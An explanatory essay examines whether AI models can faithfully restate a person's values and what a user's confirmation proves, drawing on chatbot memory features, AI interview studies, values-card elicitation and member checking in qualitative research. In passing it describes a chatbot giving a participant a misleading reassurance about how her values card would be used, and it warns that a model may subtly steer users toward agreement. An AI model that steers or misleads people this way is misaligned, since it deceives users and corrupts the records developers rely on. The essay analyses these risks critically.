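# Can an AI model faithfully restate a person's values, and what does their confirmation show?

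## What it means to restate someone's values and ask for confirmation

An AI model can write a *restatement*, a short summary in its own words of what a person seems to value, and then ask the person whether it is right. A *confirmation* is the person's reply that the summary is right, with or without edits. Companies and researchers use this procedure, or parts of it, to personalise chatbots, run interviews at scale and work out how AI models ought to behave. Nobody can inspect another person's values directly, so asking the person seems the natural way to check the summary. How good the check is depends on how people read, answer and make up their minds, which survey researchers, psychologists and philosophers were studying well before chatbots existed.

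### How the procedure runs

The person first answers questions about what matters to them, or talks about something else, such as a bad week at work, from which a model can infer what matters. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, then condenses what they said. It keeps some of the material, drops the rest, and restates what it keeps mostly in its own words. The person is shown the result and asked whether it is right. They can agree, object or edit it, and the model may revise it more than once in response.

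The process produces a short text that the person has approved, which is then used in place of the conversation. An assistant may consult it before giving advice or use it to tailor its answers, a researcher may treat it as data, and a developer may train a model on it. They often can't check the text against the original conversation, so any mistake the person missed stays in it.

Suppose a woman talking to a model about her father says, "I'd hate to give up my job, but I couldn't live with Dad being alone. My sister says I'm being dramatic. Money isn't the point." The model replies, "You put family above career. Is that right?" She says yes. If the model stores that restatement, it may use it a year later when she asks whether to apply for a promotion in another city.

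People did something similar long before language models existed. A counsellor repeats a client's words back to them, partly to help the client go on thinking. Qualitative researchers show their interpretations to the people they interviewed, which they call member checking. A nurse who takes a drug order by telephone reads it back to the doctor before acting on it. The read-back is by far the easiest of these to trust, because it has three advantages that the daughter's case lacks: the doctor already knows the dose, the dose is a number, and the nurse repeats it without interpreting anything.

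### Where it happens now

The version that reaches the most people is probably a commercial assistant's memory. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which ChatGPT wrote mostly in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that composes memories in the background from a user's past chats. Users can read and correct a summary of those memories, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that the memories can now include what ChatGPT has inferred about a person as well as what the person stated. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary is a high-level view that may omit details ChatGPT can still use. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models if the user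 has that setting on, so the same text can serve both personalisation and training.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with its assistant, Claude. Claude's older memory summarized a user's chats and updated the summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The newer one keeps short files by topic, adds to them during the conversation, and lets the user edit or delete each file. By default, Claude does not store a user's religious beliefs, politics or health, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. That excludes much of what people ordinarily mean by values. But Claude does remember the people in a user's life, so the daughter's father could well appear in a file.

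In both products, the user can find the text on a settings page, and the assistant can use it without the user's approval. (Claude does show a notice when it saves something on a sensitive topic, which comes closer to asking.) A user who hasn't corrected the summary may therefore never have opened it, so a company that counted the lack of corrections as confirmation would be overstating what it knows.

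Researchers are interested in AI interviewers because interviews bring out more than questionnaires do, and a model can interview thousands of people without taking up a human interviewer's time. *Can AI interview?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 41 people to a text chat with a human or an AI interviewer. Per minute, the AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions and drew out substantially more text. Anthropic (2025) built an interviewer that drafts a plan for researchers to edit, holds a 10-to-15-minute conversation, and then helps a researcher analyse the transcripts. The company tried it on 1,250 professionals and later opened it to users of Claude, 80,508 of whom took part.

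In that larger study, Claude restated people's values by sorting each person's answers into one main category of what they wanted from AI. Some people first talked about productivity, then raised other priorities when the interviewer asked what lay behind it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that wanting to automate e-mail turned out to be "a desire to spend more time with family". This reading may well be right, and the follow-up question gave people a chance to supply it themselves. But Claude sorted the transcripts after the interviews, so someone would still have to show each person their category and ask them to confirm it.

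Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, came closer to the full procedure. Their 66 participants in Brazil spoke with a customised version of ChatGPT about their work, asked it for a structured synthesis of the interview, and chose whether to send that synthesis to the researchers, which was a sort of tacit confirmation. The researchers did not systematically collect the conversations, so in most cases they have only the synthesis. They found that 61 of the 66 texts followed the expected format and that about nine in ten participants rated the experience positively. They note that they did not measure whether the texts matched what people had said, and they recommend validating such texts before relying on them.

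The most ambitious use is in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a model should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The interviews produced "values cards", short statements of what a person finds important in a situation. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser for that situation, and the researchers combined the judgements into a structure that developers could use as a training target. They left the training to later work. One of their six criteria for a good target is legitimacy, meaning that the people affected should "recognize and endorse" its values. In the trial, 89.1% of participants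 felt well represented.

A person's confirmation matters more for a values card than for a chatbot's memory. If the memory contains an error, the chatbot may give that user bad advice, but the user can correct it. An error in a values card, if developers trained a model on it, would help shape how the model treats people who never saw the card.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and endorsement

Did the model get the daughter right? The question runs together three different things.

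A restatement of a person's values is *faithful* if it matches what she said, without adding anything, leaving out anything important, or changing how strongly she said it. It is *accurate* if it matches what she values, whether or not she said it. She *endorses* it if she accepts it when she reads it. In a good case all three are true, which makes them easy to confuse, but any one can be true without the others.

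Suppose the model had written: "You'd hate to give up your job, you couldn't live with your father being alone, your sister thinks you're being dramatic, and money isn't the point." That would be faithful to what she said. But suppose money matters to her a great deal, because she has been poor and is frightened of being poor again, and she said otherwise out of embarrassment. The restatement is then inaccurate, and studying her words would not reveal the error. She may not endorse the restatement either. When she reads it, she may say it isn't right without being able to say what is wrong.

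The model might instead tell the same woman, "It matters to you to have an income of your own." This is unfaithful because she said something close to the opposite, and she may reject it with some anger because she does not like to think of herself that way. But it is accurate, and an old friend might rightly say the same. A system that kept only the statements she confirmed would discard it.

The sentence she did accept, "You put family above career", is not faithful to what she said. It has some support, since "couldn't live with" is stronger than "I'd hate to" and the "but" between them leans towards her father. However, the model turned a leaning in one dilemma into a standing priority, widened "Dad" to "family" and "my job" to "career", and left out the sister and the money. Suppose the sentence is also inaccurate, because for most of her life she has put her work ahead of her relatives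 and would do so again for anyone but her father. She says yes anyway, because it is close enough and pleasant to hear about herself. She has then endorsed a restatement that is neither faithful nor accurate, and the system's records don't distinguish the exchange from a success.

Confirmation also differs from endorsement, though less sharply. Confirmation is the reply, and endorsement is the acceptance that the reply normally expresses. The daughter might say yes without accepting anything, because she wants to get to the question she came with.

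### The argument from a yes to accuracy

Anyone who treats her yes as evidence that the model has understood her is relying, usually without spelling it out, on something like this argument:

1. The restatement is faithful to what the person said.
2. The person would notice an error in it.
3. Having noticed, they would say so.
4. The wording does not itself win their assent.
5. Asking does not change what is being checked.

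Therefore a yes shows that the restatement is accurate.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises, that the daughter would notice and object if the sentence were wrong, and that she did not object. Together they imply that the sentence is not wrong. The first premise is needed because of omissions, though it may seem redundant because a person who caught every error would also catch the unfaithful ones. A reader can object to a claim on the page more easily than to a missing one, and nothing in "You put family above career" would remind the daughter that she had also mentioned money. If the summary has left something out, her yes applies only to what it includes.

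The fourth premise is about wording. She might hesitate to agree with "You'd let your work suffer for your father's sake," even though it describes much the same priority as the model's sentence. If she would accept the model's flattering version but balk at this blunt one, she is agreeing partly because of the phrasing.

Fifth, she may not have ranked family and career before the model asked. Now that she has said yes, she may have a ranking, in which case the restatement fits her better than it did a minute earlier. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) hints at how this could happen. The study randomly assigned Americans either to an AI interview about what makes their lives meaningful or to writing their answers in text boxes. Afterwards, 52% of the interviewed group said they could clearly pinpoint their sources of meaning, compared with 41% of those who wrote. The interview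 caused the difference, but we can't tell from the figures whether it helped people find an answer they already had or prompted them to settle on one.

If a premise fails, the daughter's yes is weaker evidence than it seemed, but the restatement may still be right. She may say yes out of politeness to a sentence that happens to be true.

### Why the argument deserves a hearing

People usually have better access to their own values than an observer has. The model has only three sentences from the daughter. She can compare its restatement with her own experience, including how she felt the last time she left her father's house and many things she would never type into a chat window. She is therefore in a better position than the model to say if "You put family above career" is wrong.

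Psychologists who study people's sense of meaning in life start from a similar assumption. Geiecke and Jaravel quote Laura King and Joshua Hicks, who write that the field assumes people experience something they recognise as meaning and "can report on that experience". This is an assumption rather than a finding, but without it researchers would have little to study. Geiecke and Jaravel also asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well the interview captured their views, and asked the writers to rate their own text the same way. The interviews averaged 3.58 and the writers' texts 3.45. People did not give even their own writing full marks on average, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to find a model's restatement perfect.

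*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a more direct test. Twenty people chatted with a bot over several weeks and filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire about their values. A model answered the same questionnaire for each of them, based on the chats. Each person then compared the two charts without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own answers and five preferred the model's. If they had chosen at random, at least fifteen would have preferred their own about one time in fifty. The sample was small and young, with an average age of about 23, and preferring one's own chart shows that a person is consistent, not necessarily correct. Still, the result suggests that people have something to check a description against. Thirteen of the twenty left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so at least eight of those thirteen preferred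 their own chart to the model's.

A person can know their own values without knowing everything about themselves. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them, whereas a separate analysis of conversations with Claude put the figures at 47% and 49%. Anthropic offers several explanations, including that the two samples were different people, so the gap may not reflect a failure of self-knowledge. If it does, the failure is about what people do, which an observer with records can be better placed to judge. Values are harder to infer from records. All 125 creative professionals in the interview study wanted to stay in control of their work, and many admitted that AI had at times made the creative decisions. An observer who saw only those decisions might conclude that these professionals cared little about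 control.

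## What a statement of values contains and which parts a person can check

The statement "You put family above career" could describe what the daughter wants to do about her father this year, a principle she tries to live by, or the choice she would make if she could keep only one of the two. If she says yes, she confirms the meaning she had in mind, and an assistant may later act on a different one. She can check more in some kinds of statement than in others.

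### Values and what people mistake for them

Yun and colleagues distinguish values (what a person considers important) from beliefs (what she takes to be true) and preferences (what she chooses over something else). People mix these categories when they talk. The daughter might say any of the following about her father, and a model could turn each into a statement of her values.

| What she might say | Kind of statement | What it leaves open |
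|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather pay a carer than move him into a home." | Preference | Whether his comfort, her guilt or the cost lies behind it |
| "I want someone with him on weekdays by March." | Goal | What she will care about once March has come |
| "You don't put a parent in a home." | Rule | What the rule protects, and whether she would break it if he asked to go |
| "Family comes first." | Slogan | Almost everything, including whether she has ever acted on it |
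| "I want him to have someone who notices when he's low." | Value | How much of her working life she would give up for it |

People with different values can share a preference. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone may prioritise career over relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the preference looks the same either way. Similarly, they note that a slogan such as "Family Values" may signal membership of a political tribe or express a position that somebody has thought through, and a system that stores only the words cannot tell which.

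Researchers also disagree about what a value is. Yun and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". Unlike an ordinary goal, such as arranging weekday care, a value such as the daughter's concern for her father can't be completed. It also has to hold across situations. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor, who defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. They also regard values as highly dependent on context. If the daughter's concern appears only when her father would otherwise be alone, it counts as a value on Taylor's definition but is at most a sign of a broader value on Schwartz's.

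Klingefjord and colleagues reject a third definition as too vague to use. It comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who describes values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad". Under that definition, the daughter's yes would carry little authority because she can be wrong about what is good. Her yes carries more authority on what she herself values.

### A word and a score

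The shortest statement of a value is a single word, and one word can cover several concerns. Klingefjord and colleagues show this with "honesty". One person who values it watches for the limits of her evidence, another for ways a listener could misunderstand her, and another for a bodily sense that she doesn't mean what she is saying. All three would agree that they value honesty. If a model told the daughter "You value family", the statement would be false only if she were indifferent to nearly all her relatives. Her agreement wouldn't show whether she includes her sister, or what she would give up for any of them.

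A questionnaire gives a more definite result. Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992, and he, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided them more finely in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. The current list has 19, including achievement, tradition, hedonism and two kinds of benevolence. Yun and colleagues used the matching questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. Its 57 items are short descriptions of a person, three for each value, which people rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* explains that the questionnaire gives a score for each value and for four broader groups of values, but no total score. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority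 of cultural groups.

To score a value, researchers average a person's ratings of its three items and subtract the person's average over all 57 items, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose the daughter gives 6, 5 and 6 to the items about caring for people close to her, 5, 5 and 4 to those about achievement, and 4.3 on average overall. She scores 5.67 − 4.3 = 1.37 for caring and 4.67 − 4.3 = 0.37 for achievement. Both matter to her more than most things do, and caring matters more than achievement. These conclusions would be false if, say, she had misread the items or given the answers she thought a good daughter should give.

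The questionnaire doesn't measure what the model told her. Its scale for caring covers anyone in her close circle, including friends, and it has no scale for career, only for things a career might bring, such as success, money or independence. It doesn't ask about her father, so a woman who had lost both parents could have exactly the same scores.

The daughter also can't check a figure like 1.37 by introspection. She can check the individual items, but people disagree about what those mean. One of Yun and colleagues' participants wondered whether wanting a "secure and stable" country would make her sound like a Republican. Another read the model's reasoning and realized that she had misread some questions. The three items on wealth concern being wealthy, having the power that money can bring, and owning expensive things that show one's wealth. A woman who fears being poor again might accept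 the first, hesitate over the second and find the third absurd, but her average wouldn't show these differences.

With numbers, researchers can at least measure how large an error is. In Yun and colleagues' study, 30.1% of the model's ratings matched the person's own exactly and 63.6% were within a point. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people marking a six-point scale at random would be within a point of each other about 44% of the time. Researchers can also compare scores with choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), participants first answered an older 40-item version of the questionnaire and then chose between actions in a long series of everyday scenarios, so each had two profiles covering the same ten values. If the daughter's two profiles differed, someone would still have to decide which of them described her values.

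### What a person attends to when choosing

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted statements of values specific enough to judge a chatbot's answers by. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, assumes that what people look for when making a choice shows what they value. They call these criteria *attentional policies*. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. The method discards the first criterion because it is instrumental and keeps the second because it reflects something she wants to honour or cherish. In their final definition, a value is a set of non-instrumental attentional policies that a person often uses together in a certain kind of choice.

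People don't normally talk this way, so the researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to draw out the criteria. Each participant picked one of three requests that a user might send to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking what to do about a pregnancy, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the January 6th rioters used. The participant told the chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The chatbot could then use four strategies to get from that answer to a value.

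It usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when making similar choices. If she replied with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule protected. If she got stuck, it could ask about a time when she had lived by the value or, failing that, about someone she admired for it. It would ask the daughter what she looks for when she decides whether to stay late at work, what is good about not leaving a parent alone, when she last put her father first, and perhaps how her grandmother managed.

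The researchers also instructed the chatbot to check that the criteria mattered to the person in themselves. A second prompt then turned them into a values card, with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to, which the person could go on editing until satisfied. An interview with the daughter might produce a card called "Keeping Dad company", with these lines:

- signs that he is lonely and hiding it
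- evenings when nobody is due to look in on him
- arrangements that let him feel like a father and not a patient
- chances to do work she is proud of without leaving him alone for long

Each line can be false on its own. If she has never thought about her father's pride, the third line is wrong, however devoted she is. She can check the second against what she remembers of last week. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this makes a card hard to fake, because a person learns what a value directs her attention to only by living by it. That is plausible when a person has to write the list unaided, but in the trial GPT-4 wrote it and the participant only had to recognise it, which is much easier.

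The check for instrumental criteria can also leave out a concern that affects a person's choices. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of something a process like this should exclude. A good interviewer might find that the woman who fears poverty wants money for safety or independence, and put that on the card. A worse one would drop the subject, and the card would then omit her concern about money even though it still affected her choices.

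### What the trial's figures show

The trial's completion rate, the share of its 500 participants who reached a card, was 97%, and the median participant took 15 minutes. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first account of the trial, says in a note that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that in such cases the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". That may be true, but a chatbot that nearly always finds something will also produce cards for people who had nothing settled to report. The Institute says the chatbot double-checks that it has not planted a value or picked one that merely sounds good, but the 2024 paper has no figures on how often that check works.

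The 89.1% who felt well represented are better evidence, since these people had at least read their cards. Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants whether the values they had "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, so the answers cover other people's cards as well as participants' own. In two comparison groups, people voted on short statements such as "The AI should be fun", and the interviewed group gave higher ratings on every question the researchers compared. People seem to prefer a detailed card to a vague principle, though they may simply prefer a conversation to a list of statements.

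Most participants appear to have seen a card first written for someone else. An appendix to the paper explains that the system wrote a card after each interview. Before showing it, the system searched the existing cards for one expressing the same value. If it found a match, the participant saw that card instead and rated how well it represented what they cared about. About 485 people reached a card and the final collection had 85, so on these figures roughly 400 people received a shared card. According to the appendix, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well.

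Two cards matched only if a person following one would attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other. If GPT-4 applied this rule properly, the 95% is what one would hope for. It is a little surprising, though, that interviews designed to bring out personal, specific concerns produced each distinct card nearly six times on average. People's values may be more alike than their opinions, as the researchers believe, or the cards may be general enough for many people to accept one that is roughly right. Nobody in the trial appears to have received a deliberately wrong card, or *decoy*, and without some rejected decoys the figure is compatible with both explanations.

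Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants six cards, some written for the request they had chosen and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to their own request. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw that were written for their own request and 38.3% of those written for the others. The researchers took this as a sign that the cards are general, because people would have favoured cards written for their own request if the cards had been tied to their original situations. A critic could reply that a card can't contain much about a frightened girl, a parent with a lazy son or a question about rioters' weapons if it suits all three equally well.

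The test can't show whether people can pick out their own cards, because the six cards were the ones in a larger pool closest in meaning to the participant's own. Cards from other requests were shown only if they resembled what the person had said, so near-equal figures are about what one would expect. Participants did turn down more than 60% of the cards they saw, so they were discriminating on some basis, but they were asked which cards were wise. I would need a test that used random cards and asked participants which were theirs.

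These results are from 2024, and developers have long since surpassed the model used. The researchers planned to train a model on a larger collection of cards, and in *Wise AI* Klingefjord describes a small grant, now marked complete, for fine-tuning an open model on synthetic data. Synthetic cards may help to teach a model, but they can't show whether a real person's card was right. Edelman and colleagues, including all three original researchers, still present Moral Graph Elicitation as a leading example of their approach. They also call the approach "still mostly theoretical" and say it remains an open question whether the method scales to larger and more diverse populations, and whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent. Their warning about values stored as plain text also applies to cards. When a statement comes out of a long dialogue with a model, the user may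 be satisfied because the model understood them or because it subtly steered them.

### Vague statements and specific ones

A statement that rules out more tells us more, but it can also be wrong in more ways. Suppose each of the four lines on the daughter's card has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The vaguer statement "You value family" would almost certainly be true of her. A company that judged its summaries by how often users confirm them would therefore have a reason to make them vague, even though this would make them less useful.

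Yun and colleagues found signs that people give vague statements partial credit. Participants rated answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters, without knowing that a model had written some from their own chats and others from randomly chosen values. On a scale from 1 to 6, the answers based on their chats averaged between 4.80 and 4.95, depending on the question. The random ones averaged between 3.35 and 3.70, well above answers written to be the person's opposite. Some participants said the random answers were "nice", or general enough to fit any kind of value.

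A statement can also sound specific but apply to most people. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that its Chinese participants ranked stimulation, wealth and power over other people lowest, as people in other cultures do. Most people almost anywhere would be pleased to be told, "You have no great wish to control others." Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for the tendency to take such descriptions as personal.

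Adding detail helps only if the detail matters, and context, ranking and strength are often missing. Klingefjord and colleagues print an interview in which context was lost. A Christian participant received a card called "Religious Adherence", on helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She replied "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, but she still said no. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

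Her condition was the most specific thing she said about the card, and she said it repeatedly. Without it, following the card would mean doing something she believes is wrong. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the trial was meant to collect values for one model that everybody would use. So a record of her final yes would misstate both what she accepted and the use she accepted it for.

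People find it harder to rank their values, because most statements of what matters don't exclude one another. One of Yun and colleagues' participants gave full marks both to an answer in his own voice and to one meant to be his opposite, and explained that "they're not contradictory". The daughter could likewise confirm one card about her father and another about her work, and an assistant still wouldn't know which mattered more to her in deciding about the promotion. In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants do rank the cards by judging which value is wiser, but the result is the group's ranking. To learn the daughter's own ranking, someone would have to ask her to make a choice in which she couldn't satisfy both values.

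A model can easily overstate or understate how strongly a person holds a value. "It's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give," one participant told Yun and colleagues. Another had given himself a 2 for wanting power over people and rejected the model's 5. The model had mistaken his teasing of the chatbot for a desire for control. People can correct a number this way, but a card has no weights, so the daughter could confirm every line on hers without revealing whether she would only leave work an hour early for her father or would give up the job.

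The daughter can most easily check claims that she can compare with a particular memory or a choice she can picture. Averages and comparisons across her whole life are the hardest for her to check. Even with only three sentences to go on, the model could have written something easier to check: "You'd hate to give up your job, but you might do it if your father would otherwise be alone. You haven't said whether you'd do it for anyone else." She could object to the sacrifice, the condition or the word "might", and she would probably want to answer the last sentence.

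## Member checking: how researchers ask people to confirm an interpretation

Member checking is the closest social science practice to having a person confirm an AI model's restatement of their values. Qualitative researchers, who work mainly from interviews and observation, have argued for decades about how much a participant's confirmation shows.

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba argued for member checking in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* (Lane and Bourdo, 2026) quotes their claim that it is the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility". Credibility here means good grounds for thinking that the findings are true of the participants, which is roughly what an experimenter calls internal validity.

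Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) explain in *Member checking* that qualitative research needs such a technique because the same researcher often collects and interprets the data. An interviewer who expects patients to be afraid of doctors may ask about fear, notice it in the answers and build the findings around it. The participant is usually the only other person who was in the room and could object. A model that interviews the daughter and then summarises her answers also does both jobs, so member checking seems useful there too.

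### What participants see

Guba and Lincoln later listed two sorts of member check, "process and terminal", as Morse (2015) notes in *Critical Analysis of Strategies for Determining Rigor in Qualitative Inquiry*. A process check happens during the research and can be a single question. The interviewers in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asked people, "So I'm hearing you say XYZ. Is that a fair interpretation?" and encouraged corrections. A model that restates someone's values in a chat does much the same.

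Terminal checks come at the end and take more work. Birt and colleagues describe several forms, which differ in which conclusions a participant's agreement can support and in the view of knowledge they are based on.

| What the participant gets | What agreement can support | View of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript of her own interview | The transcript matches what she said | There is a fact about what she said, and the text either matches it or doesn't |
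| An interpretation of her interview, to discuss | The interpretation fits her | She and the researcher work out the meaning together |
| Draft findings, to discuss in a focus group | The group recognises the findings | The group works out the meaning together, and another group might reach a different one |
| A synthesis of everyone's interviews | She recognises her experience in the overall findings | The first view if she can only say yes or no, the second if she can add and change things |

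Researchers call the first view positivist and the others interpretive or constructionist. The limits on each form matter more than these labels. A participant who approves her transcript has not commented on the analysis that follows. If she accepts an interpretation of her own interview, that does not confirm what the researchers conclude about other participants.

A model's restatement belongs in the second row. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* suggests two questions. After a single interview, the researcher can ask whether they have understood what the participant meant. When the findings cover several people, the researcher can ask whether the participant sees her own experience in them. The daughter could answer the first question by thinking back over the conversation, but to answer the second she would have to think about her life.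 "Is that right?" could mean either, and her reply won't show which one she answered.

### The melanoma study

Birt and colleagues give an unusually full account of a member check. They had interviewed 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, to learn what shaped their decisions to see a doctor about a changing mole. They then used a procedure of their own, Synthesised Member Checking, which has five steps:

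1. Summarise the themes in everyday language, with quotations from the interviews and blank space for comments.
2. Check with someone who knows the participants that each is well enough to receive the summary.
3. Send it, and ask whether it matches the person's experience and whether they want to change or add anything.
4. Record who replies and how fully, and add their comments to the data.
5. Compare the comments with the existing findings, and report any that contradict them.

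After the second step, the researchers left out 13 people because two had died, seven were too ill, and the nurses were unsure of the addresses of four. The researchers posted 50 four-page summaries with a letter explaining that the results were not final. Twenty-eight people returned them, 16 with substantial comments, eight with brief ones and four with none. Younger patients were less likely to reply.

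Most of those who replied agreed with the statements. Only a couple of people rejected any, two in total. The researchers had planned to reanalyse any theme in which participants could not recognise their experience, and concluded that they did not need to. Eleven patients had said in their interviews that a health professional at first reassured them about their mole, so the researchers also used the mailed summary to ask a new question about what information would have helped people keep an eye on theirs.

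The wording of the statements makes the agreement less impressive. One was that people "sometimes seem to think" a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor. Even a patient who had gone to the doctor the same afternoon could agree with that. One person replied "not in my case", which doesn't contradict it. Another statement was that most people "were not actively checking their skin", and no single patient could know whether that was true. But people who answered from their own experience evidently took the statements to be about themselves. If the rest did too, their agreement means more than the wording alone would suggest.

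The second objector said no, but added that the rushed atmosphere at the surgery was a factor in staying away. Birt and colleagues reasonably counted this comment as support for another finding, about how health services affect patients' decisions. But analysts who can count a disagreement as support for a different finding will rarely have to reanalyse anything.

The 22 people who never replied may have been busy or tired of thinking about cancer, or they may not have recognised themselves in the summary and thrown it away. Birt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find out why people don't take part. They did publish the age, sex and disease stage of those who replied and those who didn't, which most researchers don't do, and the two groups were broadly similar. The substantial comments are also good evidence that at least 16 people read the summary with some care, and these comments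 fitted the original interviews well.

### How much member checks change

One way to test whether a check has any effect is to count the changes people make. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, did this for 51 interviews with senior figures in Canadian health care. They sent each person a transcript and invited corrections. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of them made a total of 342 edits. Of these, 204 (about 60%) only tidied the grammar or made a point clearer, and another 39 corrected transcription errors.

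Two of the 51 interviewees added substantial new insights. Seven removed statements, and two of those seven removed something particularly important or controversial. Most of the revised transcripts no longer matched what the person had said in the interview, because people had changed their words to what they would rather have said. Similarly, if the daughter edits the model's restatement of her values, the edit won't show whether she is correcting the model's mistake or having second thoughts about her own words.

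Smaller studies of transcripts also report few changes, which isn't surprising, since a carefully typed transcript has few errors to correct. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, seven of 31 participants took up the offer to check, and four gave minor feedback that didn't affect the analysis. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 12 of 15 people confirmed their transcripts unchanged and three made small clarifications.

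Interpretations leave more room for error, yet people seldom object to those either. The study in *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* may be the closest human parallel to the model's procedure. After each of three rounds of interviews, the researchers sent older people a summary of their own interview, which could be as many as 99 summaries for the 33 participants. One participant once felt that the researchers had misinterpreted her, and nobody else had any remarks. The researchers later visited 25 of the participants at home to discuss the interpretations, and all 25 recognised themselves "very well". The summaries may have been excellent, but some of the participants who had no remarks may not have read them.

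For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers gave twelve participants a 15-page report, then went through each finding with them and asked whether anything seemed inaccurate, overstated or missing. These questions are better than "Do you agree?" because they prompt people to point out faults. Participants still generally found the findings consistent with their experience.

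In two projects where participants did change the findings, they also had materials to work with. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, researchers sat down with six Indigenous participants and used coloured paper and markers to show how the concepts were connected. Based on the participants' responses, the researchers revised concepts that didn't match the participants' experience and merged others that overlapped.

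*A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of the hardships, or "strains", that push people towards illegal hunting and other conservation crimes around a national park in Vietnam. The researchers presented their earlier findings for comment in 18 sessions with 88 people. They showed villagers pictures of the strains, ordered by how often people had mentioned them, and asked them to rank the pictures by importance. The villagers changed the order and added new examples.

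The new order doesn't prove that the old one was wrong. The first ranking came from counting mentions, so nobody had said that one strain mattered more than another. Officials had also been present at some of the earlier interviews, which probably kept people quiet about sensitive topics. 52 of the 88 were new to the project, so they could say whether the findings fitted their lives but not whether the researchers had understood the earlier interviews. Still, people have to make their own judgement to sort a pile of pictures, but they can approve a sentence without making one. The daughter might learn more from putting "Dad", "my job", "money" and "my sister" in order than from reading a sentence that has already ordered two of them.

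### What the critics object to

In her 1993 article *Rigor or Rigor Mortis*, Margarete Sandelowski questioned member checking as a test of validity. Rakowski and colleagues cite her among scholars who doubt that participants can judge a researcher's theoretical interpretation. By the end of a study, the findings may be several steps removed from anything one person said. A participant can say whether a quotation is hers, but she has no special knowledge of whether a theory built from 60 interviews is good. In a passage that Lane and Bourdo quote, Morse goes further and argues that researchers' judgement of the analysis "must outrank" the participant's because researchers know the theory.

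Birt and colleagues reply that when researchers want their findings to change how doctors or teachers behave, the people they studied should be able to recognize their own experience in those findings. This argument is persuasive for findings about experience but less so for findings about causes. Rakowski and colleagues saw this difference when the villagers found the theory of strain harder to follow than the park staff did, though every group could discuss whether hardship and illegal hunting were connected.

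The critics' point about theory hardly applies to the model's restatement of the daughter's values. "You put family above career" is an ordinary sentence about one person, and training in theory would not make the model a better judge of it than she is. Morse's ranking would apply if the model told her that she cared for her father out of guilt over her mother, an explanation she might wrongly reject.

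In 2017, David Thomas reviewed published research that used member checks and found little evidence that they had improved the findings. He thought them unlikely to be relevant to research that aims at general theories, but useful for getting people's approval of quotations and case studies, particularly where the researcher can't guarantee anonymity. Member checks may have improved some findings without leaving evidence, because most researchers give them only a sentence or two and never say what they changed. Still, anyone who relies on the practice should be able to point to some cases where it worked, and there are few.

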